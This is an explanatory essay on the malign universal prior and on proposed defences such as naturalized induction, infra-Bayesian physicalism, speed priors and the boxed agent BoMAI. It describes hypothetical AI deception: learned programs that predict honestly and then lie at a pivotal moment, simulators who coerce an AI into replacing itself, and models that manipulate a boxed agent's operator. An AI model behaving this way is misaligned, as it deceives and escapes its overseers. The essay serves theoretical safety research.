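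Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, regards this kind of disagreement as central to the problem. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy relates it to Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two rational agents with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's probabilities. But if each agent's prior concerns what that agent will observe, their priors differ and the theorem doesn't apply. The AI may then conclude that it is in a simulation while its user, looking at the same world, has no reason to.

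Kosoy had already made this diagnosis in a review posted below Xu's essay, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu had called the distribution "very strange" and suggested that the danger might not matter in practice because the distribution is so hard to compute. Kosoy argues that any agent faces the danger, even with an ordinary notion of simplicity, if it prefers simple explanations, can reason well about which civilizations other universes contain, and is Cartesian. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses are about its own observations and actions, as if its mind were outside the world. Each hypothesis therefore needs bridge rules, which connect the state of the world to what the agent observes. In the universal distribution, the pointer and the output rule serve as bridge rules.

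The review illustrates the point with a story that involves no programs. Wizards summon a being of immense intelligence to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, and assuming that simulators exist wouldn't help it understand them better. But it can't explain why it is itself and not a milkmaid in a nearby village, or a clump of water in the sea. The existence of simulators would explain this, because they would choose to simulate whoever the world depends on. The being concludes that simulators created its experiences, and it sets out to serve those simulators.

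A commenter doubted that any argument about other universes could persuade a sensible person to do something terrible. Kosoy answered with a case where belief in a simulation would be reasonable. If the theory of simulators correctly explained the exact values of physical constants, and no other theory did, anyone in that world would have evidence for a simulation.

This example suggests how to tell a sound inference from a defective one. Everybody has access to evidence about the laws of physics, so if that evidence supports a simulation, the predictor and its users should both believe in one. If simulators explain only why the predictor's data is singled out, its users gain no evidence for a simulation. Christiano's argument relies almost entirely on this second kind of explanation, because the inhabitants' advantage comes from a shorter way to single out that data.

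Another reviewer of Xu's essay attributed the fault to the predictor's circumstances. By the convergence theorem, no computable method predicts better than the universal distribution in the long run, so simulators who want to keep their weight cannot lie. But the theorem assumes a computable source, and it can fail if the world contains the predictor or reacts to its forecasts. A commenter replied that simulators need only that some important decisions get no feedback in time and that they can recognise those decisions. Manipulation could then work even if the world doesn't react to forecasts, as long as one forecast can do permanent damage.

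### "I think, therefore God exists"

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), Cole Wyeth identifies a specific error in the universal distribution. The distribution covers every program that prints data, whether or not a predictor ever receives the data, so it doesn't include the assumption that it is "running on a computer". Yet anyone who builds a predictor knows that the predictor is part of the world. Wyeth had previously believed that the distribution simply represented good reasoning, so if it gave serious weight to a simulation, everyone else should too, and it made no sense to call the simulation an attack.

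The anthropic update depends on this error. It is a coincidence that the data reach a predictor under the plain physical hypothesis, but not under the simulators' hypothesis. Someone who already knew that the data were going to a predictor wouldn't be surprised under either hypothesis, so this fact wouldn't make either one more probable.

Wyeth compares this reasoning to an argument for intelligent design, summarized as "I think, therefore God exists." The argument is that you could have been a rock, so it is remarkable that you are a conscious being, and perhaps another conscious being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. It concludes that you had better find out what this being wants, in case it overturns the natural order to punish you.

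The comparison helps show where the surprise comes from, since only things that can think can wonder why they are what they are. But one standard objection to intelligent design, that a designer would need even more explanation than the things it designed, doesn't apply to Christiano's simulators. They evolve from simple laws, so a program doesn't have to describe them separately. Wyeth once expected Occam's razor to rule out both God and the simulators, but now thinks the universal distribution would give the argument more weight than we might.

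Wyeth also sees a sense in which the low probability the distribution assigns here is justified. The distribution is uncomputable, so if our universe is computable, nothing in it can run the distribution exactly. Any real robot would use an approximation, and Wyeth doesn't know whether the argument applies to approximations.

### A planet against its copies

Dai, who first proposed UDASSA, set out the comparison term by term in a comment that Wyeth quotes. The predictor's universe, Predictoria, and the simulators' universe, Adversaria, are deterministic and have the same laws P, but they may start differently. A civilization has colonised Adversaria and can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Each is a full-scale physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. The shortest programs that read the predictor's data from the real planet and from one of the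 copies have these lengths:

$$\text{Real planet:}\quad K(P) + K(IC_P \mid P) + K(Ptr_P \mid \ldots)$$

$$\text{One copy:}\quad K(P) + K(IC_A \mid P) + K(Ptr_{Sim} \mid \ldots)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so K(IC_P | P) is the number of bits needed to specify Predictoria's starting conditions once its laws are known. The last term in each line is the number of bits needed to specify the pointer, given everything before it.

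The first terms are identical. The second terms are about equal if both universes have equally simple beginnings. Adversaria's program doesn't need extra code for its civilization or nanobots, because they develop from the starting conditions. The pointers can use the same output rule, because a camera on a full-scale copy is the same kind of physical object as the real camera. If addresses in the two universes are equally long, one copy has the same weight as the real planet. A trillion copies at separate addresses then have a trillion times that weight together, an advantage of about 40 bits.

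Dai adds the condition that civilizations like Adversaria's must not have much less total weight than civilizations like Predictoria's, so the share of civilizations at our stage that go on to build simulations can't be too small. If one in 1,000 does, the advantage falls by 10 bits, but simulated planets still outweigh real ones by a billion to one. The builders needn't all copy the same planet, because if they choose targets in proportion to their weights, each planet's copies outweigh it by the same factor on average.

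Other assumptions matter more, as the following illustrative figures show.

| Change to Dai's assumptions | Effect on the 40-bit advantage |
|---|---|
| One civilization in 1,000 builds copies | Loses 10 bits |
| The copies exist 1,000 times later in history | Loses about 10 bits |
| The copies run on computers, and decoding them takes d extra bits | Loses d bits |
| The shortest pointer finds the project first, then picks a copy | Loses all 40 bits |

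The last row concerns the ambiguity about copying that also affects UDASSA. In the comments, Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations gives simulators a trillion times as much weight as running one.

A trillion copies therefore outweigh the original only if programs find them by separate addresses and can read them as easily as the original. Full-scale reconstruction meets the second condition, but it requires a trillion planets with convincing skies. Computer simulations would need far fewer resources, but a program would have to decode them, which could easily take more than 40 bits. Simulators could shorten the decoding by writing the results somewhere simple. Kosoy suggests their equivalent of electron spins, and supposes that this might save 100 bits compared with reading camera pixels. A saving that large would matter much more than the number of copies.

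One commenter proposed a variant in which Adversaria is Predictoria's own future. The later civilization could reuse records of the data that people once gave the predictor. Both programs would then have the same laws and starting conditions, and the simulators would know the data exactly. It is less clear what they would gain, because the decision they want to influence is already part of the history that produced them.

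### When no intervention comes

On Dai's assumptions, Predictoria should constantly expect departures from ordinary physics, perhaps in many directions at once. Each time nothing happens, the simulation hypothesis should lose some weight. Suppose the hypothesis starts with odds of a billion to one in its favour and implies a 10 per cent chance of a visible intervention at each important moment. Every uneventful moment multiplies the odds by 0.9, so they are even after 197 moments. If the chance of an intervention is only 1 per cent, the odds take about 2,060 moments to become even.

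Dai thinks simulators could prevent this decline. After an intervention, they could let the simulation run for a while, stop it, and start another from a copy in which no intervention has occurred. The number of simulations that match the predictor's history would then stay the same no matter how long that history became.

Wyeth replies that a complete description of such a simulation must also specify when the intervention happens. There are fewer than 2^20 descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so in a history of 2^40 moments, fewer than one moment in a million can have a description that short. Wyeth expects pivotal moments to be among those with short descriptions, so they must eventually become rare. A predictor that has passed most of them without an intervention should conclude that it isn't in a simulation where anyone intervenes.

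The reassurance comes slowly because a typical moment among the first billion takes only about 30 bits to specify, so the description of the next moment never suddenly becomes long.

A threat can also stay credible for longer than a promise. If simulators promise a reward for some action and the agent takes it, the missing reward counts against them. An agent that obeys a threat never finds out whether the punishment was real. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes a promise that works before anyone can test it. The simulators predict something wonderful if the AI replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible if it doesn't. By the time the wonderful thing fails to happen, the replacement is running and serves the simulators.

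### What Adversaria has to be like

Wyeth no longer considers Christiano's argument obviously flawed, but doubts that all of its conditions hold. Adversaria must meet six of them:

- It has a short program.
- Intelligent life evolves in it. If the program had to contain a definition of intelligence, it would be simpler to use that definition to find the predictor directly.
- Life evolves fairly early, a condition that Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, noticed.
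- Its inhabitants care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible universes. Wyeth suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake.
- They have enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with simulators in other universes, although none of them can compute the universal distribution and so they may find it hard to reason about each other.

Predictoria must be computable. It should preferably also be simple, because Adversaria would otherwise have to run far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

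These conditions can't all be turned into bits in the same way. The fourth may put the simulators at a disadvantage of only a few bits, as long as some inhabited universes meet it. But if no simple universe contains life, the simulators that Christiano described don't exist. Matolcsi's fallback avoids the first three conditions, because we already know of one universe where intelligent life evolved in time. It still needs simulators with the motive and the computing power, and probably some coordination between those with different goals.

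In 2024 Wyeth rejected the whole line of argument as too informal, because intuition is a poor guide to the complexity of programs. But he welcomed Matolcsi's version, which makes clear that no reliable calculation supports either version. In 2025 Wyeth estimated that the universal distribution probably isn't malign "in practice".

### Betting on the real world

An agent that accepts it might be in a simulation still has to decide what to do. Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake in the Oracle story was asking for probabilities at all. If the crisis is real, the decision determines who controls a large part of a universe, whereas in a small simulation it affects only what the simulators chose to include. The leaders should therefore have weighted each probability by how much their choice would matter.

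In the numerical example, the Oracle gave the real world a probability of 0.1 per cent. If the decision matters a million times as much in the real world as in a simulation, the real world gets about 1,000 times as much weight as all the simulations combined. The weighted chance of approval is then about 90 per cent for war and 20 per cent for surrender, almost exactly what the ordinary evidence implied.

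Matolcsi applies the same rule to everyday life. Simulators may be especially interested in how young civilizations think about simulations, so Matolcsi believes that someone thinking about simulations is probably in a short one, and that someone relaxing on a beach is less likely to be. While writing the post, Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that a message of thanks from the simulators would soon appear in the sky, but would have refused to bet $100 on it, because money has little value to someone whose simulation is about to end.

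The rule fails if the simulators can raise the stakes inside the simulation. They might make the simulation huge, or promise to reward the simulated people with resources in the outer universe. Matolcsi doesn't regard this as manipulation, because a large enough reward is a fair deal and an agent should let it affect its choices.

Whether the deal is fair depends on how much the outer universe counts, which again requires a prior. A commenter on Matolcsi's post made the general point that calculating impacts requires a prior over worlds. Using expected value removes the advantage of small simulations, but not the advantage of simple universes. Suppose an agent values universes in proportion to their weight, and the simulators' universe has a program 100 bits shorter than ours. A trillionth of a trillionth of their universe is then worth about a million universes like ours, and the agent should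 give up everything here to get it. A commenter on Wyeth's post called this a reasonable trade if the universal distribution is the correct prior, and a scam if it gives too much weight to slightly simpler universes.

Weighting by stakes also requires a fixed utility function, so an AI that is still learning its values can't use it. Neither can a pure predictor, which has no stakes to compare. One commenter proposed building an Oracle whose goal is to give accurate answers to its makers in the real universe, so that its performance in simulations doesn't matter to it. This would work if somebody could define the real universe formally, the same problem that arose for the "atheist prior".

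### Can a better decision theory help?

A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post argued that malign priors are mostly a problem of decision theory. Simulators go to the trouble of copying an agent's observations only if they expect to influence it. An agent that reliably refuses to be influenced gives them no reason to begin. The participant wrote the condition for malignity as

$$p(\text{real} \mid O) < p(\text{simulated} \mid O)$$

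where O is what the agent has observed and "simulated" means that somebody has reproduced O in order to influence the agent. The right-hand side depends on how the agent would respond. If it would take no account of the simulators, they don't simulate it, and the probability falls to zero.

The opposing participant answered that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory. If the prior is malign, nothing marks the simulators' hypotheses as theirs, so the agent treats them as ordinary beliefs about how the world works. Its model of the world suddenly predicts disaster after almost every available action. The agent can't ignore its beliefs on the grounds that they are meant to manipulate it, because that suspicion is one of its beliefs too.

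Each of them is right about a different kind of agent. An agent that can identify a threat from simulators and commit in advance to refusal may deter many of them. But when the weights are so unequal, it has to deter nearly all of them. If simulations outweigh the real world by a billion to one and refusal deters all but a millionth of them, the remaining simulations still outweigh the real world by 1,000 to one. A predictor that only reports forecasts cannot adopt a policy of refusal, because the weights of the programs determine what it reports.

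Less sophisticated agents can also be manipulated. An agent that uses causal decision theory considers only what its own actions cause, so it should have no reason to bargain with distant universes. Wyeth said that such an agent pays attention only to the universe it believes it is in, and that experience should correct a mistaken belief. A commenter pointed out that if the agent thinks 99.9 per cent of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, obeying is the best way to cause a reward. Experience can't correct the agent until the simulation and the real world differ, and by then it may have done something irreversible.

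The same commenter eventually agreed that real AI systems are unlikely to fail in this way. Early superintelligent systems would reason with rough rules of thumb, as people do, and would study problems like malign priors before committing to any formal prior. Matolcsi also doubts that training would ever produce such an Oracle. This is plausible for a system that can change how it reasons, but the system has to judge any change by some standard. If that standard is expected utility under the old prior, the simulators' hypotheses will dominate that judgement too.

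## Would a predictor that knows it is part of the world be safe from simulators?

A predictor that knows it is part of the world would remove the simulators' largest advantage, but nobody has shown that it would be safe. Wyeth pointed out that simulators can assume that a predictor receives the data, while the universal distribution doesn't include that assumption. The proposed fix replaces the predictor's hypotheses with ones in which it is a physical thing in the world, so that it makes the anthropic update itself. Theorists call this naturalized induction, and the forum page *Naturalized Induction* describes the aim as giving an AI a realistic idea of nature and its place in it.

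In the earlier example, the plain hypothesis took 2,300 bits and the inhabitants' took 2,178. A naturalized predictor starts from the assumption that it receives one of the 2^40 important data streams, so the plain hypothesis would need only 40 bits to pick out the camera's stream, instead of 300. Its total would fall to 2,040 bits, 138 fewer than the inhabitants' hypothesis. The method already defines what a predictor is, so no hypothesis has to include that definition.

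### A person in a sealed room

The forum post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a new attack on this repair, then another on each further repair. In its example, people give a predictor a string of sensor data, x, and ask for the next bits. Someone in a sealed room will produce those bits after thinking for a year, so an accurate forecast provides the answer a year early. People may act on the forecast before the predictor receives the real answer at the end of the year.

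A naturalized predictor's forecast depends on what usually follows the input x across all the predictors that receive it. Alien civilizations can influence the forecast by building their own predictors. They work out plausible values of x, feed these to their predictors, and follow each value with a message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system if the humans' predictor forecast it. If most of the predictors that receive x belong to aliens, the humans' predictor will probably forecast an alien message. The post calls this simulation warfare. The aliens need only this majority, not a simpler universe or a short output rule, and they could live in our own universe.

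They also have to reproduce x, which may be very long. The length doesn't matter if their data follow the same statistics as real data. If they build a million predictors for every real one, then among predictors that observe a typical x of any length, theirs outnumber the real ones by about a million to one. A ratio of a million to one is about 20 bits, so if slight errors in the aliens' data lose them a thousandth of a bit for each bit of x, their advantage disappears after about 20,000 bits. A long record therefore protects the predictor from civilizations that can't simulate its surroundings accurately.

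Several civilizations may compete by sending different messages. This limits the influence of each one, but it doesn't restore the probability of the person's real answer. Suppose that for every real room, 600 simulated predictors receive message A, 300 receive B and 99 receive C. The forecast then gives A a probability of 60 per cent and the real answer 0.1 per cent.

### Replica planets and importance

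One defence is to exclude simulated predictors, and the post accepts that there may be a way to tell that simulated humans aren't real. But the aliens could then use some of the many galaxies to build replicas of Dai's planet, which the post calls zoos, and influence what the person in the room says. On a zoo planet, the forecast of an alien message is correct, because a physical person in a physical room gives that message. The forecast is wrong only on the natural planet, which isn't typical of the planets where a predictor receives x.

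A natural planet usually has more influence over the universe than a zoo, so the predictor could give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe. Suppose the people on the natural planet will control a billion star systems, while each of a million zoos will control only one. If the predictor weights the natural planet and each zoo by the number of systems they will control, the natural planet gets 99.9 per cent of the weight.

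This requires a measure of importance before the predictor has learned anything about the world. Some regions of space may suit people better than others, so predictors near the better regions should count for more. If the measure assigns high value to a worthless region, the aliens can give the zoos access to it and lose little. In the example, if each of the million zoos gets 1,000 dead star systems and the measure counts them in full, the natural planet's share falls to about half. The post compares this to bargaining with distant aliens without knowing which resources one values. Its author is pessimistic about getting the measure right, and reports that Christiano was too.

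A commenter replied that nobody has to define importance by hand, because an agent with the correct utility function will act as if it were on the planet where its choices matter most. But this doesn't help an agent that is still learning its utility function from a teacher, like the value learners described earlier.

### Pointing to the agent's own code

The commenter proposes two changes that would work together. One makes the honest hypothesis about as probable as the simulators' hypotheses, and the other helps the agent act sensibly while it is unsure which is true.

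To make the honest hypothesis more probable, the commenter suggests letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code in only a few bits. A hypothesis can then be "find the place where this code exists, and read the data that reach it". Suppose the code is a million bits long, the instructions for finding it and reading its data take 100 bits, and our laws take 2,000. If the hypothesis has to contain the whole code, it takes 1,002,100 bits, far more than the plain hypothesis. If a reference to the code takes only five bits, the total is 2,105, which is 73 bits shorter than the inhabitants' hypothesis in the earlier example.

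Simulators' hypotheses can also refer to the code, but they still have to specify both the simulators' universe and the choice of ours. Designers could also provide a model of physics or a description of how the agent's sensors work, which would shorten hypotheses in a similar way. These additions don't exclude simulators who run the same code in the same universe, because a search for the code also finds their copies.

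The commenter's other change relies on simulators having to predict accurately most of the time to keep their weight. Suppose the honest hypothesis and the simulators' hypothesis agree about what the teacher will do for the next 11 months and disagree about the twelfth. If the agent gives very little weight to times when its hypotheses disagree, it learns what the teacher is trying to achieve in the first 11 months, which might include keeping control of the agent and saving resources for later. The commenter thinks that pursuing these intermediate goals could produce good behaviour. The post's author considers this a decent approach if intermediate goals are enough and the designers use bootstrapping to extend the method in stages.

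This works only if the agent notices the disagreement. If the honest hypothesis has a probability of 2^-100, the agent will be practically certain of the simulators' forecast for the twelfth month too. So the honest hypothesis first needs the discount, or something with the same effect.

The discount also assumes that a hypothesis can identify where the code is running. Finding a file that contains the code doesn't show that it is running there, and a sufficiently contrived decoding can make almost any physical object appear to run almost any program.

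### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a theory that defines what it means for the world to run a program. Kosoy and Appel start from the problem of bridge rules, which they think probably take more bits to specify than the laws of physics.

The need for bridge rules also makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until every pixel turns black, and that a constant of nature then changes. This exception is extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles and fields, because the laws of physics would have to single out one camera. But it takes only a few extra bits to describe in terms of the agent's observations, so a universal predictor still gives the hypothesis significant weight.

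*Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* (2021) also attributes the simulators' advantage to bridge rules. One commenter objected that there are too few simple universes to attack so many complicated ones. The bit counts above account for this by including the bits that the inhabitants use to choose our universe and data stream. Long enough bridge rules in the honest hypothesis would offset those bits, but nothing offsets them if that hypothesis needs no bridge rules.

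In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis describes the world without taking any observer's point of view. It is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own code. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output from that program would have made the physical world different.

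In the AXRP interview, Kosoy explains how an agent would use this to find itself. Suppose it wants to know whether a hypothesis implies that it will see a red room. It considers two cases in which its code receives a red room as input. In one the code outputs raising the left hand, and in the other, raising the right. If the physical world would differ between these cases, the universe is running the code on that input, so the agent should expect to see a red room.

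Whether the universe runs a program can be a matter of degree. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.4 in total, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Ordinary probabilities are not enough for this test. The bridge transform swaps one output of a program for another and checks whether the result still fits the hypothesis. Suppose nothing physical depends on a certain program, and the agent gives each of its two outputs, 0 and 1, a probability of 1/2. Swapping every 1 for a 0 produces the belief that the output is certainly 0, which doesn't fit the hypothesis, so the program would wrongly count as running. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis avoids this because it is a set of probability distributions, which can include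 every possible belief about the output, so the swapped belief still fits. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by how well it does under the worst distribution in the set.

Kosoy says that under this theory it makes no difference whether a universe runs an agent once or 80 times on the same input, so simulators gain nothing by making more copies of the same experience. But if a universe contains both a real planet and a replica on which the agent later sees something else, the agent has to consider both. Simulators could also run the agent on nearly every possible history, which would allow a short hypothesis to fit almost any data. Kosoy and Appel expect such hypotheses to have little influence on the agent in most cases, because under them everything happens whatever the agent does.

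The agent's values have to refer to programs too. If they referred to physical objects such as paperclips, each hypothesis would need a rule for identifying paperclips among particles and fields. Simulators could exploit that rule by encoding a world full of paperclips in the simplest features of their own universe. Under the theory, an agent that values paperclips wants the universe to run computations of a world that contains them. As Kosoy acknowledges, such an agent can't prefer a real thing to a simulation of it. If it values happy people, it would actually want what a simulator offers when it offers to run a million of them.

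### Claims and theorems

Kosoy and Appel write that simulators could still attack a physicalist agent, but that the simulators' hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. They expect this to make defences based on consensus possible. For example, an agent might ask for human approval unless every hypothesis with a probability above one in 1,000 implies that an action is safe. This would stop the simulators if the true hypothesis had a probability of 1 per cent. It would fail if the simulators had a 100-bit advantage, and if the threshold were lowered to 2^-100, countless bad hypotheses would make the agent ask for approval before almost every action.

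Nobody has proved that the simulators' advantage becomes small enough. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform is mathematically well behaved and that, under certain assumptions, their theory agrees with the ordinary one when there is a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment. These theorems don't limit how much a physicalist agent can lose. Kosoy expects that some simple limits can be proved. For example, if a harmless experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

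Kosoy also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would satisfy a version of Aumann's agreement theorem. This would prevent disputes like the one between Matolcsi's Oracle and farmer, if an AI's users also reasoned as physicalists.

The original theory has an awkward restriction, the monotonicity principle. Its bridge transform can never rule out that a program is running somewhere, so an agent that plans for the worst can't usefully try to prevent one from running. It can't, for instance, want a simulation of suffering not to run. Under this restriction, a selfish agent treats death as the worst outcome and counts only its best-off copy. Simulators could exploit this by promising one copy a wonderful life if the agent obeys, since the agent would ignore what happened to its other copies.

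*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction with a new bridge transform, based on the cases in which the physical world reveals as little as possible about the outputs of programs. A drawback is that making a hypothesis more precise can now add possibilities to the result. The post describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining hole. Physicalist agents still have no regret bounds, which are limits on how much an agent loses by having to learn about its world. According to the post, such bounds are essential for proving that an agent is safe.

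An agent using the universal distribution may not discover physicalism for itself, even though the distribution includes every computable hypothesis. A physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's source code. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code, and the hypothesis would be infinitely long. Kosoy and Appel argue that a highly intelligent computable agent must have complex code, so it would give physicalism a very low initial probability. They suggest that measuring complexity relative to the agent's own code (the source-code discount) could put physicalist and ordinary hypotheses on a roughly equal footing.

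### Agents that predict themselves

Other researchers have stayed closer to AIXI but extended what it predicts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove the common claim that AIXI fails as an agent inside the world. They study a variant that models the agent's actions and percepts together. Wyeth's forum summary reports both positive and negative results.

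Meulemans and colleagues go further with agents that treat themselves as part of a universe and predict their own actions as well as their observations. With reflective oracles, these agents can predict one another consistently. A member of the team said in a forum discussion that they were mainly interested in how several agents learn together.

This solves a different problem from the one that simulators exploit. The agents still have to predict a particular sequence of actions and percepts, so a program that computes a physical world needs a pointer and an output rule to produce that sequence, and a simulator's program might need fewer bits for them. The oracles might even help simulators, because the enlarged set of hypotheses can include universes whose inhabitants also have access to an oracle. That could weaken nostalgebraist's objection that inhabitants of a computable universe can't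 work out what an uncomputable predictor will do.

The agents also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, an agent like this cooperates because it expects its copy to do the same. Meulemans and colleagues present this as an advantage. But if simulators run copies of the agent and reward them for obeying, the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to obey.

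## Do limits on computing time remove the simulators' advantage?

A penalty on computing time can give programs that compute whole universes less weight than smaller, faster ones. That would remove the simulators Christiano described, who evolve from simple laws over immense periods. The penalty wouldn't remove a compact program that has its own goals, or one that works out what simulators want without running them, and nobody has shown that honest programs would outweigh these. The most direct protection against such programs is to have the learner ask a person for help whenever its leading hypotheses disagree, but the guarantees are very weak when the honest hypothesis starts with little weight.

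### Charging for time

For a string x, the Levin complexity mentioned earlier (length plus the logarithm of running time) is

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\big[\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\big]$$

Here t(p,x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, so doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit. Rathmanner and Hutter list Levin complexity among the computable substitutes for K(x). A speed prior applies the same idea to the universal distribution. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one by dividing each program's usual weight by its running time:

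$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002. Its postulate, which *The New AI* restates, is that the strings no method can compute within t steps should have a total probability of at most about 1/t. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's prior weights a program of length ℓ and running time t by roughly 2^(-2ℓ)/t, so it counts length twice.

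We can illustrate the effect of these penalties by adding a local model, which describes only the camera and its surroundings, to the earlier example's programs for our universe and the inhabitants' universe. The running times and the length of the local model are invented.

| Program | Length (bits) | Steps | Length + log time | Twice length + log time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | 2,500 | 2^60 | 2,560 | 5,060 |
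| Our universe | 2,300 | 2^400 | 2,700 | 5,000 |
| Inhabitants' universe | 2,178 | 2^500 | 2,678 | 4,856 |

If programs are weighted by length alone, the inhabitants' program has 2^322 times the weight of the local model. Under the prior of Filan and colleagues, the local model has 2^118 times the weight of the inhabitants' program. Under Schmidhuber's version, the inhabitants' program again has more weight, by a factor of 2^204, because that version doubles the penalty for the local model's extra length.

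A logarithmic penalty on computing time is small, since even 2^500 steps add only 500 bits. A local model can't derive anything from the history of the universe, so it has to contain every fact about the surroundings that affects the camera. If those facts took 10,000 bits, the inhabitants' predictions would get more weight than the local model's under both priors.

The speed prior's clear advantage over the universal distribution is that someone who has run every program for t steps knows how much weight could still be missing, because programs that need more than t steps add at most 1/t to S(x). Filan and colleagues prove that their prior is computable in doubly exponential time, and that no polynomial-time method can compute it. They also prove an error bound for sources whose probabilities a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate up to a constant factor. If such a source is deterministic,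 the number of errors in the first n bits grows at most like log n. The count can keep growing because the true program takes longer to print longer data, so it keeps losing weight.

### Thinking about simulators without running them

A program can do what the inhabitants want without computing their universe. Christiano's predictor reasoned about inhabitants in the abstract, and a program inside the prior could too. It might consist of a general reasoner and a short statement of the task. The reasoner would conclude that simple universes contain civilizations, that some of them would copy important data, and that they would want a particular forecast now. If the program is 2,400 bits long and runs for 2^70 steps, its total under Levin's measure, which adds the base-2 logarithm of running time to program length, is 2,470 bits, 90 fewer than the local model's.

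Limiting computing time weakens the argument in one respect. The universal distribution doesn't penalize programs for the time that evolution takes, so simple laws can produce intelligent reasoners with almost no extra bits. A fast program has to contain its reasoner from the start. An honest program could use the same reasoner to think about the camera directly, so the reasoner in a dishonest program needs some reason to defer to simulators. It might have one if its own prior is malign. It might also have goals of its own, in which case it can mislead the predictor without any simulators.

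### Induction with a cut-off

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposed a cruder limit, which gives equal probability to every program of N bits and discards those that run for more than T steps. Shorter programs still get more weight, because a program that needs only K of its N bits gets a share of 2^-K.

The original error bound carries over to this predictor. If a forecast gave the actual outcome probability p, its loss is log2(1/p) bits. Over all the data, the predictor's total loss is at most K bits more than that of any K-bit program within the limits. The commenter preferred this predictor for thinking about AI because everything in it is finite and computable.

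Another participant objected that a time limit will usually exclude programs that simulate our own universe, because doing so takes an enormous amount of computation. The surviving programs would then be whatever a brute-force search found that happened to predict well, perhaps another induction method with a better prior, rather than hypotheses about what the world is like. The defender replied that most science outside particle physics already consists of efficient approximations. The critic accepted that scientists use approximations, but pointed out that they don't count an approximation's complexity against the theory behind it. For example, they don't judge the theory of evolution by the length of the shortcuts biologists use to apply it.

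The defender doubted that running a program inside an induction method could ever be the shortest way to get that program's forecasts. The critic thought it could, because a moderately complex world may take more bits to describe than many methods of learning about it. A direct description has to contain the details that a short learner can pick up from the data. The critic worried that the learner might have goals, predict accurately for as long as it liked, and then mislead the predictor when this served those goals.

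The defender answered with the error bound, but this bound, like the original, limits the total error, not when errors occur. If the program with goals is 20 bits shorter than a 1,000-bit honest one, a single confident lie uses up only about 20 of the 1,000 bits of error that the bound allows, and one lie may be enough to do permanent damage. A program can also lie about the results of actions that nobody takes, and no data will ever contradict it. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound could rule out programs with goals.

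Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an error bound of this type for Bayesian learning on neural networks. Earlier bounds from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how such models generalize, assume that all inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. Bushnaq's bound doesn't need that assumption, so it still holds if a network receives very different inputs after training, which makes it useful for reasoning about deployment. But this bound also limits only the total expected error, so it doesn't rule out a well-timed lie.

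### A boxed agent and its prizes

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) builds a resource limit into a complete agent called BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. BoMAI runs in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI maximizes only the reward in the current episode. Power over the outside world is useless to it because it receives all of that reward before anything outside can change.

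BoMAI has to learn from experience how its reward is determined, however. In one model of the world, the reward is what the operator types. In another, it is whatever the computer's memory contains a year later. Both models predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so experience can't show which is right. But an agent that believes the second model has a reason to trick the operator into tampering with the memory after leaving the room. BoMAI acts on its single most probable model, so the prior has to favour the first model.

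In the original design, the prior penalized the number of steps a model needed per episode, on the theory that keeping track of the outside world takes extra steps. Cohen presented this design in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and offered prizes for good comments. The largest prize, $120, went to Dai for an objection about simulated aliens.

Dai noted that known methods for simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer can take exponential time. If the reference machine is an ordinary computer, an accurate model of the room could be so slow that BoMAI wouldn't adopt it for a very long time. Until then, the leading model might be an alien superintelligence that runs efficiently on the machine and invents its own shortcuts for predicting the operator. It would eventually have BoMAI print a message that takes control of the operator's mind.

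Cohen replied that the aliens must predict the operator by some method, and a program containing only that method would be faster than one containing aliens who choose it. The objection was that the method might take far more bits to write down than a program containing aliens who would discover it. One commenter compared the problem to programming a robot, stranded on a planet without technology, to reach another star. A list of solutions to every problem on the way could be much longer than a program for a general intelligence that wants to get there.

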